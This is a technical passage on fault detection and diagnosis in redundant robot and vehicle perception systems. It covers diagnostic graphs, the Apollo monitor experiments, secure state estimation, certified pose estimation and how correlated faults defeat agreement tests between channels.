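A *diagnostic graph* connects each test to the failure modes in its scope. It can also include prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module with a faulty output is itself faulty. The list of all test results is called the *syndrome*, and the monitor must infer the faults from it.

For Weaker-OR tests, Antonante and colleagues search for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. Let fᵢ be 1 if failure mode i is active and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then solves this problem:

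minimize f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

subject to: for every failed test, the fᵢ in its scope add up to at least 1

Another constraint encodes the rule about modules and outputs. The problem is an integer program. Such programs can be slow to solve in general, but a perception system has only tens to hundreds of failure modes, and the algorithm took about 3 milliseconds in the experiments.

Passed tests do not appear in the problem. If every test passes, nothing forces any fᵢ to be 1, so the smallest set is empty and the algorithm returns "no fault". It returns the same answer when all the channels share an error, so "no fault" is only the smallest explanation of the results, and larger ones remain possible.

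### Three channels and three tests

Suppose channels A, B and C read 24.0, 24.2 and 20.1 m, with ε = 0.25 m and δ = 0.5 m. The test between A and B passes, and both tests that involve C fail. One fault in C explains both failures, while a fault in A alone would leave the failed test between B and C unexplained. The algorithm therefore reports C. Whether it is right depends on where the obstacle is:

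| Obstacle at | Errors of A, B and C | Channels actually faulty | Channel reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.1 m | −0.1, +0.1, −4.0 m | C | C |
| 20.0 m | +4.0, +4.2, +0.1 m | A and B | C |

In the second row, A and B share an error and the algorithm reports the only correct channel as faulty.

Under the Weak-OR model, the syndrome means that either only C is faulty, only A and B are faulty, or all three are. We can single out C only if we assume at most one fault. Under the Weaker-OR model, even that assumption doesn't guarantee that the tests will identify the faulty channel, because C could be the only faulty channel and still pass both of its tests.

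Other syndromes have several smallest explanations. With the earlier readings of 20.0, 20.4 and 20.8 m, a fault in either outer channel would explain the one failed test, so the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. If all three tests fail, at least two channels must be faulty, and faults in any two would explain the failures.

Antonante and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version that finds the most likely set of faults using a *factor graph*, a network that represents how probabilities depend on one another. Their main test model, Noisy-OR, assigns each fault a detection probability p_d and each nonfaulty mode a false-alarm probability p_a. The probability of PASS is the product of (1 − p_d) for every fault in the test's scope and (1 − p_a) for every nonfaulty mode.

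This model handles false alarms but represents shared errors badly. With p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.05, it gives two channels a 0.095 probability of passing their test if one is faulty and 0.01 if both are. But two channels that share an error nearly always pass. Under the model, the syndrome above is about 90 times as probable if C is faulty as if A and B are, even before accounting for how rare double faults are.

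### How many faults can the tests identify?

A diagnostic graph is *κ-diagnosable* if, whenever at most κ failure modes are active, the syndrome determines exactly which ones. Equivalently, no two different sets of up to κ active failure modes can produce the same syndrome.

The idea comes from research in the 1960s on computers whose processors test one another. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, brought it to perception. For Weak-OR tests that each compare two failure modes, three conditions together guarantee that a graph with N failure modes is κ-diagnosable:

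- N is at least 2κ + 1, so nonfaulty modes are always in the majority.
- Every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests.
- No large group of modes has too few tests linking it to the rest. For each q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q modes must share tests with more than q modes outside the group.

The majority condition is necessary because faulty channels may all agree with one another. Tests within the faulty and nonfaulty groups then pass and tests between them fail, whichever group is faulty, so we can tell the groups apart only by their sizes. Without the condition on the number of tests, every channel compared with D could be faulty, and their tests with D could then fail whether or not D is faulty.

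Three channels with three pairwise Weak-OR tests meet the conditions for κ = 1, but two faults would violate the majority condition. Adding channels does not necessarily help. The 2020 paper describes a localization system with 11 modules, each tested by at least two others. That many tests per module would be enough for κ = 2, but a group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group, so the system is only 1-diagnosable.

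Tests across time can increase κ. In the same paper, Antonante and colleagues combine three snapshots of the modules that publish 100 times a second, all taken within 0.02 seconds. Each snapshot is 1-diagnosable, and adding tests between them makes the combined graph 3-diagnosable. But this graph has a separate copy of each module for each snapshot, so a module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults. The guarantee therefore still covers only one persistently faulty module.

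### The Apollo experiments

In 2022 Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The LGSVL driving simulator supplied the sensor data and the true positions of all obstacles. The system had four modules: a camera detector, a lidar detector, a radar detector and a fusion module. Each module had one failure mode, and its output had three more (missed or phantom obstacles, wrong positions and wrong classes), for a total of 16. They compared every pair of outputs for each kind of error, which gave 18 tests.

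This graph is 5-diagnosable with OR tests, 3-diagnosable with Weak-OR tests and 0-diagnosable with Weaker-OR tests. These numbers count failure modes instead of channels. A faulty output also makes its module faulty, so two faulty outputs activate at least four failure modes. With Weak-OR tests, the guarantee therefore covers only one faulty output at a time and excludes an error that the camera and lidar share. The fusion module does not provide an independent estimate either, because it computes its output from the other three.

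The researchers simulated ten scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, and varied the weather and time of day. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, collected 1,650 samples, and kept 165 of them for testing. For comparison, they included two simple rules. One marks every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. The other assigns the fault to whichever of the two modules ranks lower in a fixed order of reliability: radar, fusion, lidar, camera.

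| Method | Correct labels, all failure modes | Correct labels, outputs only | Correct on whether any fault was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30% | 96.72% | 76.67% |
| Fixed reliability order | 92.39% | 94.65% | 89.09% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06% | 93.69% | 89.09% |
| Everything in scope | 84.85% | 89.09% | 89.09% |

The factor graph labelled the most failure modes correctly, but the fixed order came within one percentage point of it and beat the smallest-set algorithm. Monitors based on graph neural networks, which learn to predict the faults directly, did not beat the factor graph overall. High accuracy is easier to reach when most failure modes are inactive. The factor graph missed about a third of the active ones (its recall was 67.12%).

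Raising an alarm whenever any test fails worked better for detection than the factor graph, which can treat a failed test as a false alarm. This simple approach was still wrong on about 18 of the 165 test samples.

The researchers also simulated a deer crossing the road, a scenario they had not used for training. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the consistency test between them failed. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so no test failed, and the alarm stopped for a few metres until the radar detected the deer again. In ten runs under different conditions, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, and the monitor raised no false alarms.

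### What the PAC bounds promise

κ-diagnosability offers no help when tests sometimes give false alarms, because almost any syndrome can then occur. Antonante and colleagues therefore add a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound, which limits a monitor's average number of mistakes with a stated confidence. A mistake here is a failure mode that the monitor labels wrongly.

Let ĥ be the average number of mistakes per sample on m labelled samples, and N the number of failure modes. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average h satisfies

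h ≤ ĥ + N √(ln(2/α) / 2m)

For 16 failure modes and 95% confidence, the second term is about 1.7 mistakes with 165 samples and about 0.5 with 1,650.

The bound assumes that the samples are independent and that faults and test results have the same distribution in them as when the car uses the monitor. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in one simulated drive are not independent. Simulated scenarios are also weak evidence about real roads, where shared errors may be more or less common.

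Even on the right distribution, a low average can include rare but dangerous cases. Suppose the camera and lidar share an error on one input in 10,000, and the monitor then mislabels all 16 failure modes. This adds only 0.0016 to the average number of mistakes. The bound also applies only to the number of wrong labels, so it does not limit the distance error in metres.

Antonante and colleagues then derive a probability that the monitor makes at most γ mistakes on a single input, but this probability does not follow from a bound on the average number of mistakes. If a monitor makes 16 mistakes on one input in ten and none on the others, its average is 1.6. For γ = 2 and a large enough sample, their formula gives a probability close to 1, but the true probability is 0.9.

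### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Some newer monitors do not depend on disagreement between channels. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns readable rules for when a perception component is untrustworthy. *EvoEye* (2026) monitors the messages between driving modules, including perception outputs.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri et al., 2025) describes a monitor that identifies faults without redundant sensors. The monitor tests intermediate results, such as the sharpness of an image and the number of features found in it. It compares the test results with the distribution predicted for each possible fault and updates the probability of each fault as new results arrive. It can also choose the manoeuvre that best distinguishes the possible faults.

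In a simulation of a spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid, all the methods compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that chose its own manoeuvres identified the mild ones. The same fault produced different test results from different viewpoints, so a fixed threshold can cause false alarms. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time, and the designer has to list the possible faults in advance.

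In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison of camera and lidar objects from the model car to a Volkswagen ID.3. Their design requires a majority of perception models to confirm every object in the region of interest, but they installed only two models, so a disagreement leaves no majority. In a car park, they put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, and the lidar model did not recognize a vehicle. The consistency test failed and the car made an emergency stop, but the test could not show which model was wrong.

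Aslam and colleagues added a second monitor that checks whether camera images resemble the training data. It raised an alarm for a person lying on the road, and stopped after they retrained the perception model on the recorded scene. Because this monitor does not compare channels, it could raise an alarm even if the camera and lidar both missed the person. They evaluated the two monitors separately and only qualitatively, so they give no rates of false alarms or missed faults.

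## What if the channels measure different quantities?

A wheel encoder measures speed and a lidar measures distance, so their readings cannot agree within a tolerance δ as two distance estimates can. But they can still conflict. If the lidar's distance to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 3 m in half a second while the encoder reads 12 m/s, at least one sensor is wrong. To check the sensors against each other, a monitor looks for a single *state* of the car, here a distance and a speed, that fits all the readings. A state *fits* a reading if the value it predicts differs from the reading by no more than the sensor's noise bound ε.

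A good fit alone does not bound the error. An encoder reading of 12 m/s fits a car 20 m from the obstacle as well as it fits one 60 m away. The true state always fits the nonfaulty readings, so an estimate that also fits them is guaranteed to be close to the true state only if all the states that fit those readings are close together.

### Recovering the state after removing any 2s sensors

Suppose at most s of a car's n sensors are faulty. Control theorists call finding the car's true state despite the faults *secure state estimation*, because they were thinking of attackers who take over some of the sensors.

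Leave noise aside at first. Over a short period, a nonfaulty sensor i produces a list of readings

yᵢ = Oᵢx

where x is the state at the start and the matrix Oᵢ combines what the sensor measures with the equations of motion. For a car that approaches at constant speed, a lidar that takes readings half a second apart returns d and d − 0.5v. Those two numbers determine both the distance d and the speed v. An encoder returns v twice, which leaves d unknown however long it runs.

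The estimator searches for a state that fits at least n − s sensors. The true state x always does, but another state x′ might too. Each fails to fit at most s sensors, so at least n − 2s sensors fit both. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, x and x′ must be the same. The estimator therefore finds the true state whenever the state can still be determined after removing any 2s sensors, a condition called *2s-sparse observability*.

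Every estimator needs this condition. Suppose that after removing some 2s sensors, the remaining ones cannot distinguish x from x′. Suppose also that s of the removed sensors report what they would measure in state x, and the other s report what they would measure in state x′. The same readings could then come from state x with the second group faulty or from state x′ with the first group faulty, so no estimator can determine which state is the true one.

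With five sensors and two faults, removing 2s = 4 sensors leaves one, so every sensor must be able to determine the state by itself. Five distance sensors meet this condition, but four distance sensors and an encoder do not, because the encoder cannot determine distance by itself. For example, two of the distance sensors could initially read 20 m and the other two 60 m, with all four readings falling at 12 m/s. The encoder's reading of 12 m/s is consistent with both pairs, so it cannot show which pair is faulty.

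If only one of the five sensors can be faulty, any three must be enough to determine the state. Three distance sensors and two encoders meet this condition, because any three of them include a distance sensor. When every sensor can determine the whole state, the condition reduces to n ≥ 2s + 1, the same majority of non-faulty sensors that the median requires.

Full agreement allows weaker requirements, as it does for channels that estimate the same quantity. If one state fits all n sensors, it also fits the nonfaulty ones, of which there are at least n − s. The state is then correct as long as every set of n − s sensors determines it. Three distance sensors and two encoders can therefore tolerate two faults when one state fits all five.

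The same counting applies when n computers jointly minimize a sum of cost functions and up to t of them may send false information. They can find the exact minimum for the honest computers only under *2t-redundancy*, meaning that the summed cost functions of any n − 2t honest computers have the same minimizer as the sum for all the honest ones. Secure state estimation without noise is a special case in which each cost function measures how badly a candidate state fits one sensor's readings.

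### How noise turns exact recovery into an error bound

Now let each nonfaulty reading be off by up to ε. The estimator accepts a state x̂ if it fits at least n − s sensors within ε. As before, at least n − 2s nonfaulty sensors fit both x̂ and the true state x. On each of their readings, the predictions of the two states differ by at most 2ε. Put the m readings from these sensors into one list, with a matrix O that predicts them from the state. Then

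‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2ε√m / σ_min(O)

where σ_min(O), the smallest singular value of O, is the smallest factor by which O can change the length of a vector. If some change in the state barely affects the readings, σ_min is small and the bound is large. Since nobody knows which sensors are nonfaulty, the designer has to use the worst bound over all sets of n − 2s sensors.

Suppose a lidar with ε = 0.2 m is the only sensor certain to fit both the true and estimated states. The estimated distance at its first reading can be wrong by up to 2ε, or 0.4 m. With a second reading half a second later, the estimated change in distance can be wrong by up to 0.8 m, so the estimated speed can be wrong by up to 1.6 m/s. If the readings are 2 seconds apart, the speed error is at most 0.4 m/s.

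A longer period gives a tighter bound but requires stronger assumptions. At most s different sensors can be faulty at any time in the period, counted together, and the car must move as the equations predict. If it brakes while the estimator assumes constant speed, even nonfaulty readings may not fit the equations.

### Point measurements as redundant channels

A robot may use hundreds of point measurements to locate an object in a camera image or a lidar scan. For example, a neural network might mark a car's wheels and headlights, and a second algorithm then computes the car's *pose* (its position and orientation). No single point determines the pose, so each one acts like a sensor that measures only part of the state. In this field, a measurement that follows the model up to bounded noise is an *inlier*, and any other is an *outlier*.

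Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, asks when an algorithm is guaranteed to return an estimate close to the truth despite outliers. He calls the conditions on the measurements an *estimation contract*. His model is

yᵢ = Aᵢᵀx + noise

where the matrix Aᵢ is known and the noise on an inlier has length at most c̄. The outliers can take any values, including ones that an adversary chose after seeing the inliers.

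One of his contracts covers *consensus maximization*, which picks the estimate that fits the most measurements within c̄. Let k be the smallest number of measurements that can determine the estimate. For the pose of a rigid object from matched 3D points, k = 3. The contract requires that:

- at least (n + k)/2 of the n measurements are inliers
- any k inliers determine the estimate uniquely.

The true state fits every inlier, so the winning estimate must fit at least that many measurements. Two sets of at least (n + k)/2 measurements out of n have at least k in common. The winning estimate therefore fits at least k inliers, and these keep it close to the truth. The bound has the same form as for the sensors:

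‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2c̄√m / σ_min

Here m can be any number from k up to the guaranteed overlap. Because it is unknown which of the algorithm's chosen measurements are inliers, σ_min is the smallest value over all subsets of m of those measurements.

The requirement that any k inliers determine the estimate is easy to overlook. Carlone illustrates it by fitting a plane to 15 points, of which 9 are inliers and 6 are outliers. Nine inliers would be just enough if any three of them determined the plane. But the outliers all lie on a second plane, and 4 of the inliers lie on the line where the two planes cross. The second plane therefore fits 6 + 4 = 10 points, while the true plane fits only 9. If no three inliers had been on one line, the second plane could have contained at most two of them and fit at most 8 points.

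### Finding the best fit is not enough

The contract applies to the estimate that actually fits the most measurements. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. Newer algorithms instead solve a *relaxation*, an easier problem that drops some of the constraints. When the original problem is to minimize some quantity, the relaxation gives a lower limit on that quantity for every estimate. If the algorithm finds an estimate that reaches this limit, it has proved that no other estimate fits better. This proof is called a *certificate of optimality*.

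For the 15 points, a certificate of optimality for the wrong plane would be valid, since that plane does fit the most points. Carlone suggests that a robot can trust an estimate that has such a certificate and discard or handle with care one that doesn't. Trusting a certified estimate is safe only if the measurements also meet the contract. The robot can check the certificate at run time, but it can't check the contract, because it doesn't know which measurements are inliers.

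Talak, Peng and Carlone (2023), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, warn that a certificate of optimality does not cover the software that supplies the measurements. If a feature detector produces mostly wrong points, the optimization can find the best fit to them and still return a wrong pose. TEASER++, which aligns 3D points and can provide such certificates, is one of a group of methods that work with up to 99% random outliers. When Talak and colleagues combined it with a standard method for matching surface features, it found the correct pose in 26% to 50% of tests for each of six simulated objects. They counted a pose as correct if the average distance between the estimated and true surfaces was below 5% of the object's diameter.

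Even when the contract holds and the algorithm has found the best fit, the error bound can be too large to use. Carlone tested this on synthetic problems of finding the rotation between two sets of 50 directions. He used a closely related method that limits the penalty for each outlier, and the certificates confirmed that it had found the best fit. The actual error stayed below 1 degree at every outlier rate he tried, but the bound he could compute from sets of five measurements was larger than the trivial limit that holds for any two rotations. A larger set gave a much better bound, but choosing it required knowing the true inliers, which is possible only in simulation.

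Carlone also proves bounds that do not require a certificate of optimality. Instead, they need a stronger condition on the inliers, *certifiable anti-concentration*. Roughly, whatever change one makes to the estimate, only a small share of the inliers may be nearly unaffected by it. If a share α of the measurements are inliers, with α above one half, the error of the consensus method's relaxation is at most

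M(αη/2 + 2(1 − α)/α)

where M is the largest possible length of x, and a smaller η requires a stricter form of the condition. With 10% outliers and η = 0.01, this is about 0.23M. For a rotation, that corresponds to about 16 degrees. Carlone found that real measurements often do not meet the condition, at least in the forms that a computer can check quickly.

### Why a majority of outliers leaves a list

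Random outliers rarely fit a common estimate, so a small group of inliers can still be the largest group that fits a single estimate. This is how some methods cope with 99% outliers. But outliers can have a common cause. Carlone gives the example of a robot that estimates its own motion from points in a camera image. If a large moving object fills most of the view, most of the points lie on that object and fit a single wrong motion very well.

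Suppose that 25 of 100 points lie on the road and buildings, and 25 lie on each of three trucks moving in different directions. Four motions then fit 25 points each. An algorithm given only the fraction of inliers, one quarter, cannot determine which motion is correct, but it can return all four, and one of them will be close to the truth.

Carlone adapts an algorithm of this kind from statistics, where it is called *list-decodable regression*. It solves a relaxation that spreads its weight over many groups of measurements that fit together, then randomly draws candidates according to these weights. The list contains N/α candidates, where the user chooses N. For the trucks, N = 10 gives 40 candidates. If at least 1% of the measurements are inliers and N = 10, at least one candidate is within ηM of the truth with at least 99% probability. The guarantee again requires certifiable anti-concentration.

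A planner can use such a list without knowing which candidate is right. The car can brake for the shortest distance the list allows, as it would with a fused interval, but then one false candidate nearby is enough to stop it.

### Two certificates for an object's pose

Talak and colleagues put the check for other possible answers into the perception system itself. Their method receives a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points on the visible side of an object, and a computer model of the object's shape. Consider all the poses that could have produced these points. The true pose is one of them. The method then makes two checks:

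- *Observable correctness*: the estimated pose is also one of them.
- *Non-degeneracy*: no two of these poses are more than a small distance apart.

If both hold, the estimate and the true pose belong to the same small set, so the estimate must be close to the truth. It does not matter how the neural network produced the estimate. The checks can also use a larger set that is easier to describe, as long as it contains every possible pose and is still small enough.

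If a mug is symmetrical apart from its handle and the handle is out of view, the visible points fit the model at many different rotations. An estimate with the handle pointing left passes the check for observable correctness, and so does one with the handle pointing away from the camera. The non-degeneracy check should fail, because the possible poses are far apart. If the handle comes into view, its points rule out the wrong rotations.

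Talak and colleagues built these checks into a pose estimator called C-3PO. A neural network locates a fixed set of *keypoints* on the object, and a correction step moves them so that the model fits the point cloud better. The estimate passes observable correctness if every measured point lies within a tolerance τ of the model in its estimated pose. To check non-degeneracy, the designer chooses groups of keypoints that should be enough to determine the pose, such as several on the mug's handle. The estimate passes this check if every keypoint in at least one group lies close to a measured point.

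Under their assumptions, if the sensor noise is at most ε and both checks pass, every point on the estimated model's surface is within about τ + ε of the real object's surface, and vice versa. With a tolerance τ of 8 mm and noise ε of up to 2 mm, the error is at most about 10 mm. This bound resembles the ε + δ bound for agreeing channels, with the model taking the place of the second channel.

The proof also assumes that the chosen groups of keypoints determine the pose. Talak and colleagues say that this is hard to prove, so they picked the groups by hand and tested them in experiments. Two of the objects below had simulated depth images, and the cracker box came from a dataset recorded with a real camera. For the cracker box, they counted an estimate as correct if its average error was below 2 cm.

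| Object | Correct overall | Passed observable correctness | Correct among these | Passed both checks | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (simulated) | 78% | 100% | 78% | 32% | 100% |
| Mug (simulated) | 68% | 82% | 82.93% | 22% | 100% |
| Cracker box (real) | 68% | 98% | 69.39% | 42% | 100% |

The observable correctness check removed none of the wrong estimates for the cap. When its visor is hidden, the cap fits the model at many rotations, like the mug when its handle is hidden. Adding the non-degeneracy check removed every wrong estimate for all three objects, but it also removed many correct ones. More than half of the correct estimates for the cap failed at least one of the two checks.

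The perfect scores are encouraging, but they come from few examples. The percentages are consistent with 50 test inputs per object. If that is the number used, only 48 estimates passed both checks across the three objects, 11 of them for the mug. Even if the 48 were independent samples, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

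The experiments also tested a weaker property than the one in the theorem, because they scored the average distance between the two surfaces, while the theorem limits the largest distance. Talak and colleagues chose the largest distance for their theory because an average can miss large errors in small parts of an object. For example, a handle in the wrong place may barely change the average for a mug, although it matters when a robot has to grasp the mug.

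Observable correctness worked well against a different kind of mistake, in which the input is the wrong type of object. The researchers trained five versions of C-3PO, each for one type of object, and gave each version point clouds of the other four types. None of the resulting estimates passed. A chair does not fit the model of a table in any pose, so checking the fit is enough to reject it.

### Checking the fit alone

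Talak and colleagues assume that every point in the cloud belongs to the object. In practice, another network separates the object from its background, and it often includes points from neighboring surfaces. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (Shi, Talak and colleagues, 2023) changes the method to handle such points. An estimate passes if at least 90% of the measured points lie close to the model and the model's outline covers nearly all of the image area that the network assigned to the object.

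They left out the non-degeneracy check and say their method therefore has no formal guarantee. They give the imperfect separation of objects as the main reason. They still found the check for fit very useful in practice. In one test, they randomly shifted 80% of the keypoints by up to 30% of the object's diameter in each direction. After correction, about 80% of the estimates passed the check, and these were highly accurate.

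Tolerating foreign points makes it harder to rule out other poses. If up to 10% of the points are foreign and at least 90% fit the estimate, only 80% are certain to be both genuine and well fitted. A guarantee would require the pose to be recoverable from any 80% of the points, just as the car's state must be recoverable after removing 2s sensors. For example, a mug's handle may be in full view but account for only 8% of the points. The other 92% lie on the round body and fit the model at any rotation, so an estimate with the handle on the wrong side still passes the 3D check. The outline check can catch the mistake only if the handle takes up more of the image than that check's tolerance allows.

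Shi and colleagues used the checks mainly to select training data. They ran several pose estimators on unlabeled images and trained all of them on each estimate that passed. In one experiment, the share of estimates that passed rose from 19% to 80% after 3,000 training steps. On selected household objects, the final accuracy scores were on average 10% higher than those of CosyPose, an existing estimator trained with labels.

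This kind of training can also spread errors. If a wrong pose passes the checks, it becomes a training example for every other estimator in the group, and they may all learn the same mistake. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence than agreement between estimators trained separately.

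## How likely is a shared error when channels agree?

The error bound for agreeing channels holds on an input only if at most f channels are faulty on that input, and nobody can guarantee this for every input a car will meet. On the LandShark robot, at least two of the three speed sensors were sometimes faulty at once. A designer can still ask how often more than f channels are faulty while the channels agree.

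### From a fault limit to a probability

Take a camera and a lidar with ε = 0.25 m and δ = 0.5 m. Draw an input at random from all the situations in which the car will use them, and let p be the probability that a given channel is faulty on it. If the two channels agree and at least one is nonfaulty, both errors are at most ε + δ, or 0.75 m. A larger error can therefore pass the test only if both channels are faulty:

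P(agree and an error exceeds ε + δ) ≤ P(both faulty)

The left side is the share of all inputs on which the car accepts a distance that is wrong by more than the bound. Once the channels have agreed, the relevant share is the one among inputs with agreement, so we divide by P(agree):

P(an error exceeds ε + δ, given agreement) ≤ P(both faulty) / P(agree)

With δ = 2ε, two nonfaulty channels always agree, so P(agree) is at least 1 − 2p. For p = 0.001, that is at least 0.998, so dividing by P(agree) barely changes the bound on the risk. The division matters more when agreement is rare. If the channels agree on only 1% of inputs in heavy snow and are both faulty on 0.5%, the bound on the risk given agreement is 50%.

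The car can count how often its channels agree without knowing any true distance, but estimating P(both faulty) requires either labelled data or an assumption about how the faults depend on each other.

### What correlation does to the risk

If the faults are independent, P(both faulty) = p². To allow for dependence, let X₁ be 1 if the camera is faulty and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ in the same way for the lidar. Each has variance p(1 − p), and their correlation is

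ρ = (P(both faulty) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the joint probability gives

P(both faulty) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use this formula in the approximate form p² + ρp. They call a correlation of 0.01 extremely weak and say that values this low are rare in nature. Between simple image classifiers, they measured values around 0.6. For p = 0.001 and a car that decides twice a second, the formula gives:

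| Correlation ρ | P(both faulty) | Chance that one channel is faulty if the other is | One joint fault on average every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 139 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 1.1% | 13 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 60% | 14 minutes |

Even the extremely weak correlation makes joint faults 11 times as frequent as they would be if faults were independent. When p is much smaller than ρ, the p² term is negligible, and a second channel reduces the risk by a factor of about 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, this factor is about 100, and making both channels more reliable does not increase it.

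ρ is the correlation between faults, which may be very different from the correlation between errors in metres. Suppose fog makes both channels wrong by several metres, each in a random direction, and neither is ever faulty otherwise. Their faults then always coincide, so ρ = 1, even though their errors in metres are uncorrelated.

### The bound without any assumption about dependence

Whenever both channels are faulty, the camera is faulty, and so is the lidar. The joint probability therefore cannot exceed either of the two separate ones:

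P(both faulty) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Statisticians call this a Fréchet bound. No smaller bound holds in general, because the rarer fault might occur only when the other one does. If the camera is faulty on 0.1% of inputs and the lidar on 1%, the lidar could be faulty every time the camera is. If their errors also match each time, the test detects none of the camera's faults.

The camera alone has an error above ε on 0.1% of inputs. Without evidence about how the camera's and lidar's faults depend on each other, the agreement test guarantees only that the error exceeds the larger bound ε + δ on at most 0.1% of inputs. Comparing the camera with the lidar therefore adds nothing to the guarantee we already have from the camera's fault rate.

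### When two faulty channels still disagree

A joint fault passes the test only if the two errors are within δ of each other. If the camera reads 4 m too long and the lidar 3 m too short, their readings differ by 7 m and the test fails. The probability of an undetected joint fault is therefore

P(both faulty) × P(agree, given that both are faulty)

Suppose the faults are independent and a faulty channel's error is equally likely to take any value between 0.25 and 10 m in either direction. Two such errors are within 0.5 m of each other about 5% of the time. If each channel is faulty with probability p = 0.001, the probability that both are faulty and the fault goes undetected is about 0.00000005, a twentieth of p².

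Real errors may cluster around a few values, which makes channels with independent faults more likely to agree on a wrong value. For example, a camera and a lidar might each miss a thin barrier for unrelated reasons and both report the wall 8 m behind it.

*Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) derives exact formulas for a simpler case, in which a computer keeps two copies of the same data and checks that they are identical. Let P(e) be the probability that a copy has error pattern e, a particular set of flipped bits. The check misses an error only if both copies have the same pattern. If the copies fail independently, the probability of this is the sum of P(e)² over all error patterns.

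Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p = 0.001. If 100 error patterns are equally likely, each has probability 0.00001, and the sum of their squares is 0.00000001, a hundredth of p². If every fault produces the same pattern, the sum is p², or 0.000001.

Liu and colleagues then add a common cause. With probability θ, the two copies suffer the same fault or both escape, and otherwise they fail independently. The probability of an undetected error becomes

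θp + (1 − θ) × (the sum of P(e)²)

With θ = 0.01 and 100 equally likely patterns, this is about 0.00001, roughly 1,000 times the figure for independent faults. Almost all of it comes from the first term.

In this mixture model, the probability that both copies are wrong is θp + (1 − θ)p², which equals p² + θp(1 − p), so θ is the correlation ρ from before. But the correlation alone does not determine how many joint faults the comparison catches. With θ = 0.01, about 91% of the joint faults come from the common cause, and the comparison catches none of these.

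For a camera and a lidar, the equivalent of "the same pattern" is errors within δ of each other, which a common cause does not always produce. Heavy rain might make the lidar report nearby droplets while the camera misses the obstacle and reports something further away. Both channels are then faulty for the same reason, but their outputs differ too much to pass the agreement test. The mixture model treats every common cause as a shared error, so it is cautious.

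Reliability engineers often use a similar *beta-factor model*. They attribute a share β of each channel's fault probability to causes that always affect both channels, and treat the rest as independent:

P(both faulty) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.01 and p = 0.001, this again gives about 0.000011. The result is almost proportional to β, so a designer who guesses that β is 0.01 when it is really 0.1 underestimates the risk by nearly a factor of ten.

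### Why more agreement may not help

If a third channel also has to agree, independent faults become even less likely to go unnoticed. But if a single cause produces the same error in all three channels, they still pass the test. In the mixture model with θ = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the risk stays near 0.00001 however many channels the designer adds.

In some settings, further agreement lowers confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse police line-ups. In a fair line-up, each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. They assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and that each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

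If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before any witness makes an identification, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses all identify the suspect, then falls with each further matching identification. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect in only about 0.1% of fair line-ups, but they would all pick the suspect, guilty or not, in 35% of biased ones. Ten matching identifications therefore suggest that the line-up was biased, in which case they are not evidence of guilt.

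Unlike witnesses, good perception channels nearly always agree when they work properly. Agreement between ten of them is therefore no surprise, and confidence levels off instead of falling. But if three channels each normally have independent noise of about 0.1 m and their readings match to the millimetre for several seconds, they are probably passing on one common value. A test that only flags differences above δ would not detect this.

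### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying fault probabilities is wrong for two fallible channels because some inputs are hard for both. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which a product of probabilities is valid. The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

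Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A. Channel B is *perfect* if it never fails, however long it operates, and p_B is the probability that it is not perfect. The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
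3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and the bound is p_A × p_B.

The argument also applies to an agreement test if "B is perfect" means that channel B's error never exceeds ε. Any reading that agrees with a perfect channel is within ε + δ of the truth, so a larger error can pass only if A is faulty and B is imperfect. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the probability that such an error passes is at most 0.00001.

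The value of 0.00001 is partly a degree of belief, because it averages over the possibility that the car's channel B is perfect and the possibility that it isn't. If B is imperfect, it may share all of A's faults, and the risk is then up to 0.001 for as long as the car is in use.

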